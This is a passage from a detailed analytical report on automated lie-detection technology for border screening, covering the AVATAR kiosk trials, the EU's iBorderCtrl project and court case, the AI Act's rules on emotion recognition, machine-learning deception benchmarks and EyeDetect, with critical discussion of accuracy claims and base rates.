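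The tests exposed problems that laboratory tests can miss, as a first field trial should, and the researchers published them in their field notes. Their claim that the kiosk could conduct interviews at a border post is fair, with some allowance for the speech recognition. The proposal had envisaged a wider rollout within two years if the results justified it, but that did not happen, and the next trial was in Europe.

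### Bucharest airport

From 9 to 13 December 2013 the kiosk questioned passengers arriving at Henri Coandă airport in Bucharest. Frontex sponsored and coordinated the trial, and the Romanian border police provided the site, officers and cadets. *BORDERS' Avatar on Duty in Bucharest Airport* (2013), an announcement from the University of Arizona's Eller College of Management, describes the plan. After leaving their flights, travellers would talk to the kiosk in their own language and answer visa questions specific to their country. The kiosk would record their behaviour, physiology and words, and border guards would receive a summary on a tablet. Border specialists from EU countries, students from a Romanian police academy and European academics would give their opinions of the system.

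The trial was more ambitious than Nogales in its languages and use of sensors, but no better able to measure accuracy. The travellers were real, so nobody knew in advance which of them were lying, and the announcement does not mention any volunteers given false stories to test the kiosk. The trial's stated aims were to see how passengers and guards used the system and how it might fit into border control.

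A month later the university announced, in Nunamaker (2014), *UA-developed avatar is helping to screen new arrivals at Bucharest airport*, that the results would shape future uses of the kiosk, but it didn't report the number of travellers, the flag rate or the accuracy. Elkins later told the trade publication Airport Technology that the group could show that the system "works great in one scenario – such as in Bucharest". He may have meant that the interviews ran smoothly, since in the same conversation he described the trial as a chance to see how people interacted with the kiosk. Frontex's conclusions are unclear, and there is no public sign that it went on to use AVATAR.

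### The Canadian experiment

The Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) tested the kiosk in a project from 2015 to 2017, according to *Projects and publications supported by the DRDC Center for Security Science*, the center's list of its government-funded research. The agency led the work, with the University of Arizona and San Diego State University as partners. Elkins moved to San Diego in 2016.

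San Diego State University's *Lie-detecting Kiosk Can Catch Deceptive Travelers* (2018) reports that 82 volunteers went through a mock customs interview. Half of them carried a package of pretend drugs, so the researchers knew who was lying. The kiosk asked 17 questions while showing icons of guns, other weapons, explosives and drugs in the corners of its screen, and it recorded the volunteers' eyes, voices and movements. Eye tracking separated the two groups best, because the smugglers tended to avoid looking at the drug icon.

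Guilty people in the group's earlier experiments had looked longer at the incriminating detail, but in Canada they looked away from it. Either reaction can be explained after the fact, but a rule built on the earlier experiments would have classified these smugglers as innocent. Elkins told Airport Technology that new questions, cultures and languages turn the kiosk into "a brand new system" that has to be adapted each time.

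San Diego State University's account does not include an accuracy rate for the Canadian experiment. Even a perfect score on the about 41 innocent volunteers would have left a good deal of doubt, because a kiosk that wrongly flags 7 per cent of honest people would have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of them. At an airport, that kiosk would wrongly flag 700 of every 10,000 honest passengers.

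The partners also described the setting differently. San Diego State University said the experiment took place in an Ottawa airport in 2017. The CBSA said it had tested the machine only in a laboratory. The agency's report on the project, *Design and evaluation of biometric-enabled interview assisting traveller screening technology* (Gorodnichy, 2018), describes a "mock-up experiment" at the CBSA. Both descriptions could be true if the researchers had set up a mock checkpoint in a room at an airport, but neither describes a test on real passengers.

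The agency decided to go no further. It told the Financial Times in 2019 that both the experiment and "the technology as a whole" had "significant limitations", and that field testing was not a priority (*AI lie detector developed for airport security*). Its remarks in the article don't identify the limitations or establish that the kiosk doesn't work. But they carry more weight than most opinions of AVATAR, because the CBSA was a possible customer, had led the project and had seen the results.

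### Accuracy in the press

Publicity for the kiosk was much more confident. In March 2011, before any of the field trials, Douglas Derrick of the Arizona group told Security Today (2011) that the system had been about 89 per cent accurate in the laboratory, compared with 54 per cent for people. In December 2016, while the Canadian project was still running, San Diego State University's *The Lie-Detecting Security Kiosk of the Future* quoted Elkins as calling the system "fully ready for implementation" and said he was looking for a government agency willing to use it. The university repeated the quotation in an April 2018 article, which acknowledged that nobody was yet using the kiosk officially. Neither university article gave an accuracy rate.

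By 2019 the developers had formed a company, Discern Science International, which told the Financial Times that AVATAR was 80 to 85 per cent accurate. Verdict, a technology news site, gave the company's range as 70 to 92 per cent. Neither article included the number of people tested or the false positive rate.

The group did publish figures this high, 88 and about 95 per cent, but each came from an experiment on about 40 people and used a rule that the researchers had apparently fitted to those same people. The Nogales tests, on 258 real applicants, cannot support any accuracy figure.

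The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks, because the 54 per cent is the average from the wider research on spotting lies. A fair comparison would test people and the machine on the same suspects. When the group did something close to that, in its mock theft of a ring, the interviewers did slightly better than the laser alone.

There is also some tension between quoting an accuracy rate and denying that the kiosk detects lies. Elkins told Airport Technology that the system "doesn't make an assessment of lie or truth" and only flags reactions worth a closer look. If so, its developers should report how often a closer look finds something. If they claim 85 per cent accuracy instead, they are presenting the kiosk as a lie detector and need to show how often it wrongly flags honest people.

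Igor Baikalov, a scientist at the security firm Securonix, told Verdict that he was not very worried about false positives, because a human guard would question anyone the kiosk did not clear. This is reasonable at a border where officers already question everybody. If 10,000 travellers included ten smugglers, and the kiosk classified 85 per cent of each group correctly, it would send about 1,500 honest people to an officer, who would have questioned them anyway, and nearly 8,500 others would avoid the wait. But it would also clear one or two of the smugglers without any officer speaking to them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many smugglers the officers would have caught, which none of these trials measured.

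### Discern Science

The University of Arizona licensed AVATAR to Discern in August 2018. *UA Licenses Deception-Detecting AVATAR to Startup* (Tumarkin, 2018) names Nunamaker, who had led the kiosk's development and field trials, as the company's president and chief executive. He now had a financial interest in the kiosk's success, which does not discredit the earlier work but makes independent testing more important.

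Discern had some reason for optimism. Eller College of Management's *AI Lie Detectors Could Soon Police the Borders* (December 2018) relayed a report that DHS was still considering such kiosks for border and customs checkpoints. In October 2018, Discern had formed a joint venture with an established aviation company, which it would not name, to sell the kiosk to airports. By August 2019 the partner was testing prototypes, and Discern told the Financial Times that the product could be on the market within six months. The developers were still rewording some questions that had drawn unexpected responses.

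The CBSA, which had already tried the kiosk, had ruled out further tests. Immigration authorities in Nogales, where it had also been tried, told the newspaper that they had no plans to pilot the system.

Events after 2019 are harder to establish. In July 2026, Tech Launch Arizona, the university's commercialisation office, still listed Discern among its startups and described its automated interviewing technology, but the listing is not evidence of sales. No border agency or airport is publicly known to have adopted AVATAR for routine screening, though a private customer or an undisclosed government contract remains possible.

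## iBorderCtrl, the European trials and the law that followed

While AVATAR's developers were looking for a buyer, the European Union was paying for a virtual border guard of its own. The project, iBorderCtrl (for Intelligent Portable Control System), ran from 2016 to 2019 on 4.5 million euros from the EU's research budget. It aimed to speed up checks on citizens of non-EU countries at the EU's land borders. Researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University in England supplied the lie detector.

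Travellers took the iBorderCtrl interview before they set out, rather than at the border as with AVATAR. The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* describes the procedure. The traveller logged on to a website and uploaded an image of a passport. An animated man in a navy blue uniform then asked questions such as "What is your surname?" while a webcam filmed the answers. Afterwards the traveller received a QR code, which an officer at the border scanned with a tablet. The officer also took fingerprints and compared the face from the interview with the passport. The tablet displayed a score out of 100 for truthfulness. People the software classified as having lied were rated medium or high risk, depending on how many of their answers it considered false.

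The interview was one part of a larger system. *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2020) lists the other parts, which included biometric matching, a check on whether documents were genuine, and a tool that combined the results into an overall risk assessment, though the officer still made the decision.

The developers also planned for the guard's manner to change after each answer, depending on how deceptive that answer had seemed. As with AVATAR's adaptive script, one false alarm could then have led to another.

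### How Silent Talker works

The lie detector was based on Silent Talker, an earlier system that the Manchester group had patented. It uses artificial neural networks, which are statistical models that learn a task by adjusting themselves to fit examples. O’Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, describe the version for the border, which works in five steps:

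1. One set of networks finds the face and eyes in each frame of the video.
2. Another set detects the state of each feature, such as whether the left eye is open, half closed or closed.
3. The software tracks how these states change over one second (30 frames) and condenses the result into 38 numbers.
4. A final network turns the 38 numbers into a score from −1 for truthful to +1 for deceptive.
5. The software averages the scores across an answer. An average of 0.05 or more counts as deceptive, −0.05 or less as truthful, and anything in between as unknown.

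The group calls the small movements in the second and third steps microgestures. A microgesture, such as an eye going from open to half closed, has no meaning on its own. Microgestures are simpler than the microexpressions that Paul Ekman taught to airport screeners, which are supposed to reveal a hidden emotion. O'Shea and colleagues wrote that the research on microexpressions was not persuasive evidence for using them at borders.

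Silent Talker's developers accepted that no single movement gives away a liar. The system instead looks for combinations of movements that were more common among the liars in its training data. The developers expected stress, mental effort, self-control and pleasure in fooling someone to affect these combinations, but the software can work without identifying which of them matters. They saw this as a strength, because the system would still work if a psychologist's theory about a particular gesture turned out to be wrong. But without a theory, the only reason to trust the system is its performance on people it has not seen before, so the case for it depends heavily on the quality of the tests. Early experiments had put its accuracy at between 74 and 87 per cent.

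### The test on 32 people

For the border version, O'Shea and colleagues again simulated guilt. Fifteen volunteers told the truth. They used their own names, talked about a real friend or relative and packed a suitcase with ordinary holiday items, including a boxed bottle of perfume. The other 17 received a false name, a short life story and an invented relative. They packed the same suitcase, but an accomplice of the researchers then put a forbidden item in the perfume box, either a test tube of pretend infectious material, soap powder standing in for drugs, or an agricultural product such as seeds. To raise the stakes, some of those with the test tube also watched a video about turning diseases into weapons.

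Everyone then answered 13 questions, such as "What is in your case?" and "Where were you born?" The guard was a still picture with a synthetic voice, not the animated guard that travellers would later meet, and a hidden researcher decided when to move on to the next question.

The truthful volunteers talked about their own lives, while the lying volunteers recited a story they had just learned. A network could therefore separate the two groups by detecting the effort of remembering a script. A smuggler travelling under his own name would not have to make that effort.

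The researchers cut the video into 86,586 one-second slices and tested the software in two ways. In the first test, they divided the slices at random, using 70 per cent for training, 20 for tuning and 10 for testing. The best network correctly classified 96.55 per cent of the truthful test slices and 96.78 per cent of the deceptive ones. But slices from the same person appeared in both the training and test data, so the network could succeed by recognising people.

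The slices also seem to have overlapped. Each volunteer had about 2,700, which would require 45 minutes of usable video if each slice covered a separate second. But Khan, Crockett and colleagues (2021), in *Deception in the eyes of deceiver*, report that interviews in a similar later experiment lasted three to six minutes. Neighbouring slices therefore probably shared most of their frames, and many test slices would have been near copies of training slices. O'Shea and colleagues acknowledged that this first method built some of each person's characteristics into the model.

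The second method was a proper held-out test. The researchers set aside one truthful and one deceptive volunteer, trained the network on the other 30 and tested it on the pair. They did this nine times with randomly chosen pairs.

| Run | Truthful volunteer | Correct | Deceptive volunteer | Correct |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | Man | 100% | Man | 57% |
| 2 | Man | 50% | Woman | 36% |
| 3 | Man | 50% | Woman | 100% |
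| 4 | Man | 90% | Woman | 100% |
| 5 | Man | 100% | Man | 10% |
| 6 | Man | 72% | Man | 100% |
| 7 | Man | 100% | Woman | 100% |
| 8 | Woman | 38% | Woman | 100% |
| 9 | Man | 80% | Man | 60% |
| Average | | 75.55% | | 73.66% |

Later reports about iBorderCtrl took their "75 per cent accuracy" from these averages. Each percentage seems to be the share of one person's answers or slices that the software got right, so the 75 per cent is not the share of people it classified correctly. At most 18 people were tested in this way. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from 57 to 94 per cent for truthful people and from 47 to 100 per cent for deceptive people. Even so, guessing would be unlikely to produce combined results this good, so the software probably did find some difference between the two groups.

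That difference may have been partly one of gender. The 32 volunteers were 22 men and ten women, and seven of the women were in the deceptive group. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik report that gender was one of the 38 numbers the network received. Classifying every woman as deceptive and every man as truthful, without using microgestures, would have been correct for 19 of the 32 volunteers, or 59 per cent.

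The nine runs fit this suspicion. The software averaged 87 per cent on deceptive women but only 57 per cent on deceptive men, and the only truthful woman had the lowest score of any truthful volunteer. The sample is far too small to prove that the network had learned to classify women as deceptive more readily, but the researchers could have checked by removing gender from the inputs and balancing the groups. O'Shea and colleagues did acknowledge that the imbalance might have affected the results.

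The sample was also ethnically uneven, with 22 white European volunteers and ten whom the researchers classed as Asian or Arabic. Among the truthful volunteers in the nine runs, the two groups averaged 76 and 75 per cent, but those averages come from only five and four runs respectively.

The group called the results promising and expected more training data to improve accuracy on new people. More data from people playing the same roles would mainly make the software better at recognising role players, though the group's view was reasonable for a first experiment with an untuned system, and larger samples often help.

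### Pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia

The partners then piloted the whole system with border agencies in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Taking part was voluntary, and the pilots were due to end in August 2019.

A reporter for The Intercept tried the system before crossing from Serbia into Hungary that year. She answered all 16 questions honestly, but the software judged four of her answers false and gave her a score of 48. A Hungarian officer told her the result meant she should undergo further checks, but nobody carried them out. Travellers did not normally see their results, and the reporter got hers only by making a request under European privacy law.

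One mistake does not establish an error rate, but this one is about what we would expect from the 2018 test. If the software wrongly flags roughly a quarter of honest answers, an honest person giving 16 answers would get about four flags on average. If the errors were independent, only about one honest traveller in 100 would get none. The errors probably cluster in certain people, since three of the truthful volunteers in the test had perfect scores. More travellers would then avoid being flagged, but the same people might fail every time they crossed.

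Like the AVATAR trials in Nogales and Bucharest, the pilots on real travellers could show whether the equipment worked, but not how accurately it detected lies.

### A million travellers

Suppose the lie detector really were 75 per cent accurate for both liars and truthful people, and a million travellers took the test. Suppose also that one in 1,000 was lying about something serious, such as smuggling weapons, and everyone else told the truth. The one-in-1,000 rate is an assumption, because nobody knows the real rate.

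| | Serious liars | Truthful travellers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 750 | 249,750 |
| Passed | 250 | 749,250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |

The system flags 250,500 people, of whom 750 are serious liars. The positive predictive value is therefore 0.3 per cent, or about one in 334. If officers spent five minutes on each person flagged, they would need almost 21,000 hours, or about 28 hours for every liar in the group, and they would still have to work out who was lying.

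The software would have to be far more accurate to help. For half of its flags to be correct, the system could wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,300 truthful travellers while still catching three-quarters of the liars. In the 2018 test, it got about one in four wrong.

As with AVATAR, officers could use the flags to sort the queue. The system would flag a quarter of travellers, including three-quarters of the serious liars, which is better than picking a quarter at random. But the other 250 liars would get a lighter check than they do now. The project's 2018 test also did not compare the software with border guards.

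### The critics and the project's replies

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, of Cardiff University, made a similar calculation with the exact figures from the 2018 test. They found that even if 5 per cent of travellers were lying, only 13.7 per cent of those flagged would be liars. About one traveller in four would have to lie before a flag was more likely to be right than wrong. This is their most damaging argument, because it holds even if the developers' accuracy figures are correct.

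Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik also concluded that the model had very likely overfitted, meaning that it had learned the peculiarities of its training examples. In each run, the network had to learn the effect of 38 measurements from only 30 people. Having tens of thousands of slices did not solve this, because slices from the same person resemble each other. Overfitting would explain the 96 per cent in the first test and the large swings between runs in the second. It does not explain why the software did better than chance on people it had never seen, which is more likely due to luck, gender or the difference between remembering a script and talking about one's own life.

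They also object that iBorderCtrl filmed at 30 frames a second, while researchers who study microexpressions typically film at 200. This objection is less convincing, because O'Shea and colleagues were not looking for microexpressions, and 30 frames a second may be enough to record a closing eye. But an ordinary webcam will capture less detail in a badly lit kitchen than in a laboratory.

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik also questioned the inferences the system depends on. The software has to infer a mental state from facial movements and a lie from the mental state, and the border agency then has to infer a threat from the lie. Each inference can fail separately. A traveller who is lying, for example, may only be hiding a boyfriend his family disapproves of. Ray Bull, a professor of criminal investigation who has advised British police on interviewing, told The Intercept that there was no evidence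 that microgestures could be used to detect lies accurately, and called the project "not credible".

Giovanni Buttarelli, then the EU's data protection supervisor, feared that the system might discriminate by ethnic origin. The project's website replied that the test was voluntary and that problems of discrimination and human dignity "therefore cannot occur". This does not follow, because a test that people are free to refuse can still be less accurate for some groups than for others. A voluntary test would also be of little use against smugglers, who could decline it, so any serious use of the system would probably have to be compulsory.

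Khan and colleagues, a group of developers that included O'Shea and Crockett, gave a better answer. They described iBorderCtrl as research into whether such technologies could work together, and held that a person should always remain involved in the decision. They also wrote that tools at an early stage of development had little influence on the overall risk assessment, and that the system ignored a tool's result if the data were poor. If the lie detector carried little weight, the system as a whole would have flagged far fewer people than the example of a million travellers suggests.

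But then the lie detector would also have contributed little. Giving a weak test a small weight is sensible, and the test can still improve the result if its errors are unrelated to those of the other checks. The partners would have had to show that adding the lie detector made the overall risk assessment more accurate, and the 2018 experiment did not test that.

Human involvement is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. An officer who sees a low score does not know why it is low and cannot quickly check. He can treat the traveller as a suspect, or he can ignore the score, as the Hungarian officer did and as many officers in Nogales did with AVATAR's flags. If officers usually ignore the scores, the system does little harm but has little purpose.

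Khan and colleagues had by then recorded another 100 volunteers, 50 in each role, with a more even mix of men and women and of ethnic groups. This corrected one fault of the first experiment, but the volunteers were still acting out a story about a suitcase. The researchers reported that eye movements seemed more informative than other facial movements, and cautioned that some of their observations "should not be interpreted as scientific conclusions".

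The Manchester researchers had developed the lie detector, designed the experiment and reported its accuracy. Members of the team also sold Silent Talker through a company of the same name. This made independent testing more important, as it did with AVATAR. O'Shea and colleagues did, however, publish enough detail for others to find the weaknesses.

### Breyer's court case

Outsiders struggled to get more information. Researchers at the Hermes Center, a digital rights group in Milan, used freedom of information law to obtain hundreds of pages about iBorderCtrl, but many were completely blacked out.

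In November 2018 Patrick Breyer, a German lawyer who later sat in the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, asked the Research Executive Agency for documents about the project's approval and for its internal reports, including those on ethics and law. The agency, which managed the EU's grant, gave him only partial access, mainly on the grounds that it had to protect the partners' commercial interests. Breyer then went to court.

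In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled partly in his favour. It found that the agency had failed to deal with his request for the approval documents, and that some of the reports contained passages, such as general discussion of ethical and legal questions, that were not commercially sensitive. But it allowed the agency to withhold information about the partners' technology and methods. The court accepted that the public had an interest in debating whether such technology was desirable and deserved public money, but considered that the results the partners had to publish could serve that debate.

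Breyer appealed to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. He argued that people need this information while a technology is being developed, when they can still influence whether it goes ahead. The court dismissed his appeal in September 2023, four years after the project ended.

The rulings protect companies that share their methods with a public research project, and without some protection fewer would take part. But the commercially sensitive details of a lie detector, such as how the software was trained and what thresholds it uses, are often the ones a scientist needs to check it. A summary written by the developers cannot replace these details. The courts ruled on what EU law on access to documents required and did not consider whether the lie detector worked.

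### TRESPASS

The EU was already funding a larger project, TRESPASS (its partners spelled it TRESSPASS), which Breyer described as iBorderCtrl's successor. Its full name was "robust risk-based screening and alert system for passengers and luggage". It received about 8 million euros and ran from 2018 to 2021.

TRESPASS depended less on an interview. Border agencies would estimate the risk each traveller posed from several sources, including observed behaviour, and adjust their checks to match. Most travellers would pass quickly, and officers would have more time for the rest. This idea is old in border control and does not need a lie detector. Customs officers apply it when they search more lorries from a known smuggling route.

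The behavioural part is harder to justify, because GAO had found little evidence for the signs used in the American SPOT programme. Combining such signs with better evidence, such as a forged document, reduces the damage they can do, but it makes their contribution difficult to measure, since a smuggler caught by the combined system might have been caught from the forged document alone.

### What the AI Act allows

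The dispute over iBorderCtrl coincided with the drafting of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans some, allows "high-risk" uses under detailed conditions and leaves most others largely unregulated.

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and education. The final AI Act of 2024 bans AI systems that infer people's emotions only in workplaces and educational institutions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. It classifies emotion recognition elsewhere as high-risk, along with AI systems used "as polygraphs or similar tools" in law enforcement and in migration, asylum and border control. A system like iBorderCtrl would therefore be high-risk but not prohibited.

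Somewhat oddly, a school may not use a camera to judge whether its pupils are bored, but a border agency may use one to judge whether an asylum seeker is lying, although the asylum seeker has much more to lose. The Act's preamble expresses serious concern about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, citing its limited reliability and the differences between cultures and individuals. Those concerns also apply at borders. Supporters of the compromise could answer that police and border agencies have stronger reasons to use such tools, and that strict conditions would keep out the bad ones.

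Developers must manage risks, keep technical records, use suitably representative data and state how accurate their system is. Authorities that use it must assign trained people to oversee it, assess its effect on fundamental rights and generally tell people when it is used to help make decisions about them. A developer would struggle to argue that a test on 32 people, with women mostly in one group, provided representative data.

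However, the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sets no minimum, so whether 75 per cent is enough is open to argument. Developers of most high-risk systems can also certify their own compliance. Outside assessors mainly review biometric systems, which include emotion recognition, so whether a particular lie detector needs outside assessment could depend on whether it counts as biometric. Outsiders will also learn little from the EU's public register of high-risk systems, because entries for policing and border control go into a section that only authorities can see.

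The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which probably exempts much of the screening that intelligence agencies do. A traditional polygraph whose charts a human examiner scores is unlikely to count as an AI system, so the Act probably does not cover it either. Classifying a tool as high-risk does not make it lawful, according to the preamble, which explicitly mentions polygraphs. An agency would still have to comply with data protection law and any national restrictions on lie detectors.

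The conditions for high-risk systems are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. As of December 2026 the relevant dates are:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, including polygraphs and similar tools in policing and migration |
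| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for public authorities' high-risk systems that were already in use or on sale when those rules began to apply |

The amendments left the treatment of lie detectors unchanged. The bans they added, which took effect on 2 December 2026, concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material.

A company that puts a lie detector on the market before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design can keep selling that model to border agencies without meeting the new conditions until August 2030, the last date in the table. An agency that wanted to avoid the rules for a while would have a reason to buy early, but there is no public sign that any EU border agency plans to do so.

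The standards meant to explain how to comply are also late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first relevant standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

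## Whether machine learning has made lie detection more accurate

The developers of iBorderCtrl's lie detector expected more training data to improve on its accuracy of roughly 75 per cent in a test with 32 volunteers. Researchers have since collected more recordings and tried far more powerful models. On some material, the best programs now distinguish lies from truth more accurately than people do. But their accuracy tends to fall when the speakers, the questions or the recording conditions change, as all three do at a border.

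### What a classifier learns

To train a classifier, researchers collect recordings of people lying and telling the truth and label each one. Software turns each recording into numbers describing, for example, facial muscle movements, gaze, pupil size or the sound of the voice. The classifier combines these into a probability that the person is lying, compares it with the label and adjusts itself to reduce the error. *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (2024) uses a standard penalty for each recording:

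Penalty = −[Y × log(p) + (1 − Y) × log(1 − p)]

In the log loss formula, y is 1 for a lie and 0 for the truth, and p is the classifier's probability of a lie. If the person is lying, the penalty is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. Anything that predicts the label lowers the penalty, even if it has nothing to do with deceit, such as a particular speaker's face or the hum of a particular microphone.

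Such a program may also work only under the conditions it was trained in. Janet Rothwell, who trained an early version of Silent Talker, said it broke down altogether if a participant wore glasses, according to MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020).

The benchmark tested several classifiers on three public video collections. The last column gives their accuracy range when trained and tested on the same collection.

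| Collection | Speakers | Clips | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Courtroom statements | 56 | 121 | 59–76% |
| People describing pictures | 35 | 325 | 54–59% |
| People describing someone they like or dislike | 80 | 320 | 53–58% |

In the last collection, everyone recorded two truths and two lies, so recognising a speaker does not help, and the programs did little better than guessing. The courtroom labels come from verdicts, which can give the same label to several clips of one person. Some of the truthful clips are statements by people whom courts later exonerated, possibly filmed in different surroundings. The best courtroom result came from sound alone, but the score does not show whether this reflects differences between recordings or a real effect of high stakes on the voice. These speakers had far more to lose than someone describing a picture.

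### Tests on unfamiliar recordings

Training on some collections and testing on another removes many of these shortcuts. In the benchmark's tests of this kind, the best methods averaged only 56 to 57 per cent. One model trained on the two laboratory collections reached 69 per cent on the courtroom clips, which suggests that some signs of lying may carry over from the laboratory to the courtroom. But this was the best result from many combinations, and the test had just 108 usable clips, so chance probably raised the score.

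Two public contests have since tested systems mainly on unfamiliar recordings. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2025) report in *SVC 2025* that 21 teams entered the first, and that the top three scored 62, 60 and 59 per cent. They compare these scores with the usual 54 per cent average for people, who judged different clips.

*SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the second contest, which 18 teams entered. The winner reached 71 per cent, using software that translated facial measurements into phrases such as "clearly active" and had a large language model interpret them. The two contests used different test material, so the rise from 62 to 71 per cent is not a clean measure of progress.

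The next two teams were about 57 per cent accurate. Zhu and colleagues give each team's F1 score, which combines the share of lies a program catches with the share of its flags that are right. The second-placed team's F1 score was 7.7 out of 100. Together with its accuracy, this implies that the team correctly flagged fewer than 2 per cent of all clips as lies. It also implies that calling every clip truthful would have been at least 56 per cent accurate. By the same arithmetic, the winner wrongly flagged at least one in six truthful clips.

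Researchers have also tried general-purpose models that take in video, sound and text together. *DeceptionX* (June 2026) describes their ability to spot deception in video as "limited". Its remedy is to train a model to explain its verdicts, using explanations written largely by another language model. An explanation may help an officer question a verdict, but a model can also learn to repeat common beliefs about liars, such as that they fidget.

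### Invented liars and real soldiers

Written answers are easier to collect than video, and a language model can generate as many as a researcher wants. In *Leveraging natural language processing, machine learning, and a knowledge-grounded language model*, Miller, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested whether these generated answers could train a lie detector. Some of the team worked at the National Center for Credibility Assessment, the Pentagon body that oversees trials of new lie detection methods across the US government.

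The real answers came from a 2019 exercise with army trainees at Fort Jackson, South Carolina. Teams of five tried to defuse simulated bombs while two members of each team secretly sabotaged the work. A computer-generated interviewer then asked everyone the same questions, and the saboteurs had orders to lie when necessary. The exercise produced too few answers to train a classifier, so the researchers had a language model invent answers for 1,000 imaginary participants, half of them saboteurs.

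The best classifier had an F1 score of 93 out of 100 on the invented answers, but no system was more than 48.7 per cent accurate on the soldiers' answers. The classifiers had probably learned to recognise lies as a language model writes them. In the printed examples for the first five questions, every invented truthful answer is longer than the matching lie, so counting words would have been enough to identify many of the lies.

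A language model working from selected reference material did best on the soldiers. It caught 70 per cent of the saboteurs, but judging by its scores, only about 41 per cent of the people it flagged were saboteurs. Two in five team members were saboteurs, so flagging people at random would have been right about as often. Miller and colleagues also compared the soldiers' word choices directly and found no difference between liars and truth tellers that remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

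Models trained on real lies can also fail on other kinds of deception. *Domain-independent deception* trained models on one kind of written deception, such as fake reviews or phishing messages, and tested them on others. The models did better than chance in ten pairings and worse than chance in eight. The review of verbal lie detection by Loconte, Festor and colleagues found a smaller average drop in performance between datasets, 4.7 percentage points, so the size of the drop depends a good deal on how similar the two tasks are.

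### EyeDetect

Most of these classifiers are research projects, but EyeDetect has been on sale since 2014. By 2018, its maker, the Utah company Converus, claimed close to 500 customers in 40 countries (Harris, 2018, *An Eye-Scanning Lie Detector Is Forging a Dystopian Future*). The customers included American police forces, and the State Department had paid to use EyeDetect on local job applicants at its embassy in Guatemala.

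Kircher and Raskin describe the method in *Laboratory and Field Research on the Ocular-motor Deception Test* (2016). Both helped develop the test and disclose a financial interest in Converus. The examinee reads statements on a screen, such as "I took the $20 from the secretary's purse", and presses a key for true or false while an infrared camera records the eyes. The laboratory version has 16 statements about one offence, 16 about another and 16 neutral ones, and the examinee goes through the whole set five times.

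The theory is that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth. The software measures pupil size, how often and how long the person's eyes rest on the text, how much they reread, and how quickly they answer. It then compares the reactions to the two offences. A strong difference suggests a lie about one of them. If there is little or no difference, the software treats the person as truthful about both, so it could miss someone who is lying about both.

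The signals are small. In one experiment, pupil size changed by less than a tenth of a millimetre on average. The developers expected liars to read incriminating statements more slowly, but liars read them faster. The developers now think that liars work harder to answer quickly, an explanation they came up with after seeing the data. Still, the faster reading has recurred in several of their experiments, whereas the AVATAR group could not show repeated effects for most of its measures.

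Accuracy has varied widely across the developers' own studies:

| Study | People | Guilty caught | Innocent cleared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven mock-crime experiments, standard test | 638 | 83% | 89% |
| Mock crime, questions about a pre-test questionnaire | 71 | 60% | 78% |
| Mock crime, indirect questions | 48 | 58% | 79% |
| National Security Agency staff, 2012 | 94 | 73% | 88% |
| National Security Agency staff, 2013 | 60 | 50% | 81% |
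| Applicants for Mexican government jobs | 154 | 85% | 88% |

In the standard experiments, overall accuracy fell only from 86 to 83 per cent on people outside the data used to build the model, a respectable result for a mock crime. The drop was larger at the National Security Agency (NSA), where a model built on the first group of staff fell from 80 to 65 per cent overall accuracy when the researchers checked it on the second. Harris is too harsh in comparing the 50 per cent detection rate with chance, because a test that flagged people at random, at the rate the model flagged innocent staff, would have caught only 19 per cent of the guilty.

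Kircher and Raskin blame the weak NSA results on the study's conditions. The researchers could not offer a reward for passing and had to take people's word for whether they had broken a security rule, and many participants were polygraph examiners who knew that failing had no consequences. These objections are fair, but the NSA study concerned real minor breaches by government staff, so it resembles security screening more closely than a staged theft from a purse does.

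The Mexican study had real job applicants and real stakes, but its deceptive and truthful groups took different tests. The 71 deceptive applicants had answered statements about illegal drugs and a second topic such as corruption, and later admitted drug use during a polygraph test. The 83 truthful applicants had answered statements about espionage and sabotage, and the researchers assumed they were innocent because such crimes are rare. The software may therefore have learned the difference between reading about drugs and reading about espionage. The study should also have tested honest applicants on the drug statements. Kircher and Raskin do acknowledge another weakness. They used data from all 154 people to choose the eye measures before testing the model.

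EyeDetect also depends on reading. Kircher and Raskin report that in unpublished pilot research it did not work on poor readers. According to Harris, Converus decided not to publish a field trial in Colombia, where the test seemed to work on well-educated airline applicants but not on less educated applicants for security jobs. The company says it now allows for reading ability. At a border, many travellers would have to read the statements in a second language, and some might not be able to read them at all.

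Customers can also have the scoring changed. A police sergeant in Georgia questioned one applicant's passing result, partly because the young man had grown up in Atlanta and might have had gang ties. A Converus executive replied that the applicant would probably have failed if the software had assumed a higher rate of guilt. The sergeant later denied any bias. Adjusting for the base rate of guilt is statistically sound when someone has measured that rate, but not when it is a guess based on where a person grew up.

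No independent replication of the test has been published. In 2016 Kircher and Raskin wrote that one team in a single laboratory had done most of the research. In 2020 a member of Converus's advisory board said he would be reluctant to use the test in the field until others had replicated it, as The Intercept later reported. The company replied that its published research covered different ages, languages and cultures, and that a comparison of more than 300 laboratory and field subjects had found no significant difference in eye responses. This answers some doubts about whether the test works on different groups of people, but it does not replace a trial by people with nothing to gain from the result.

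### Eye tracking against the polygraph

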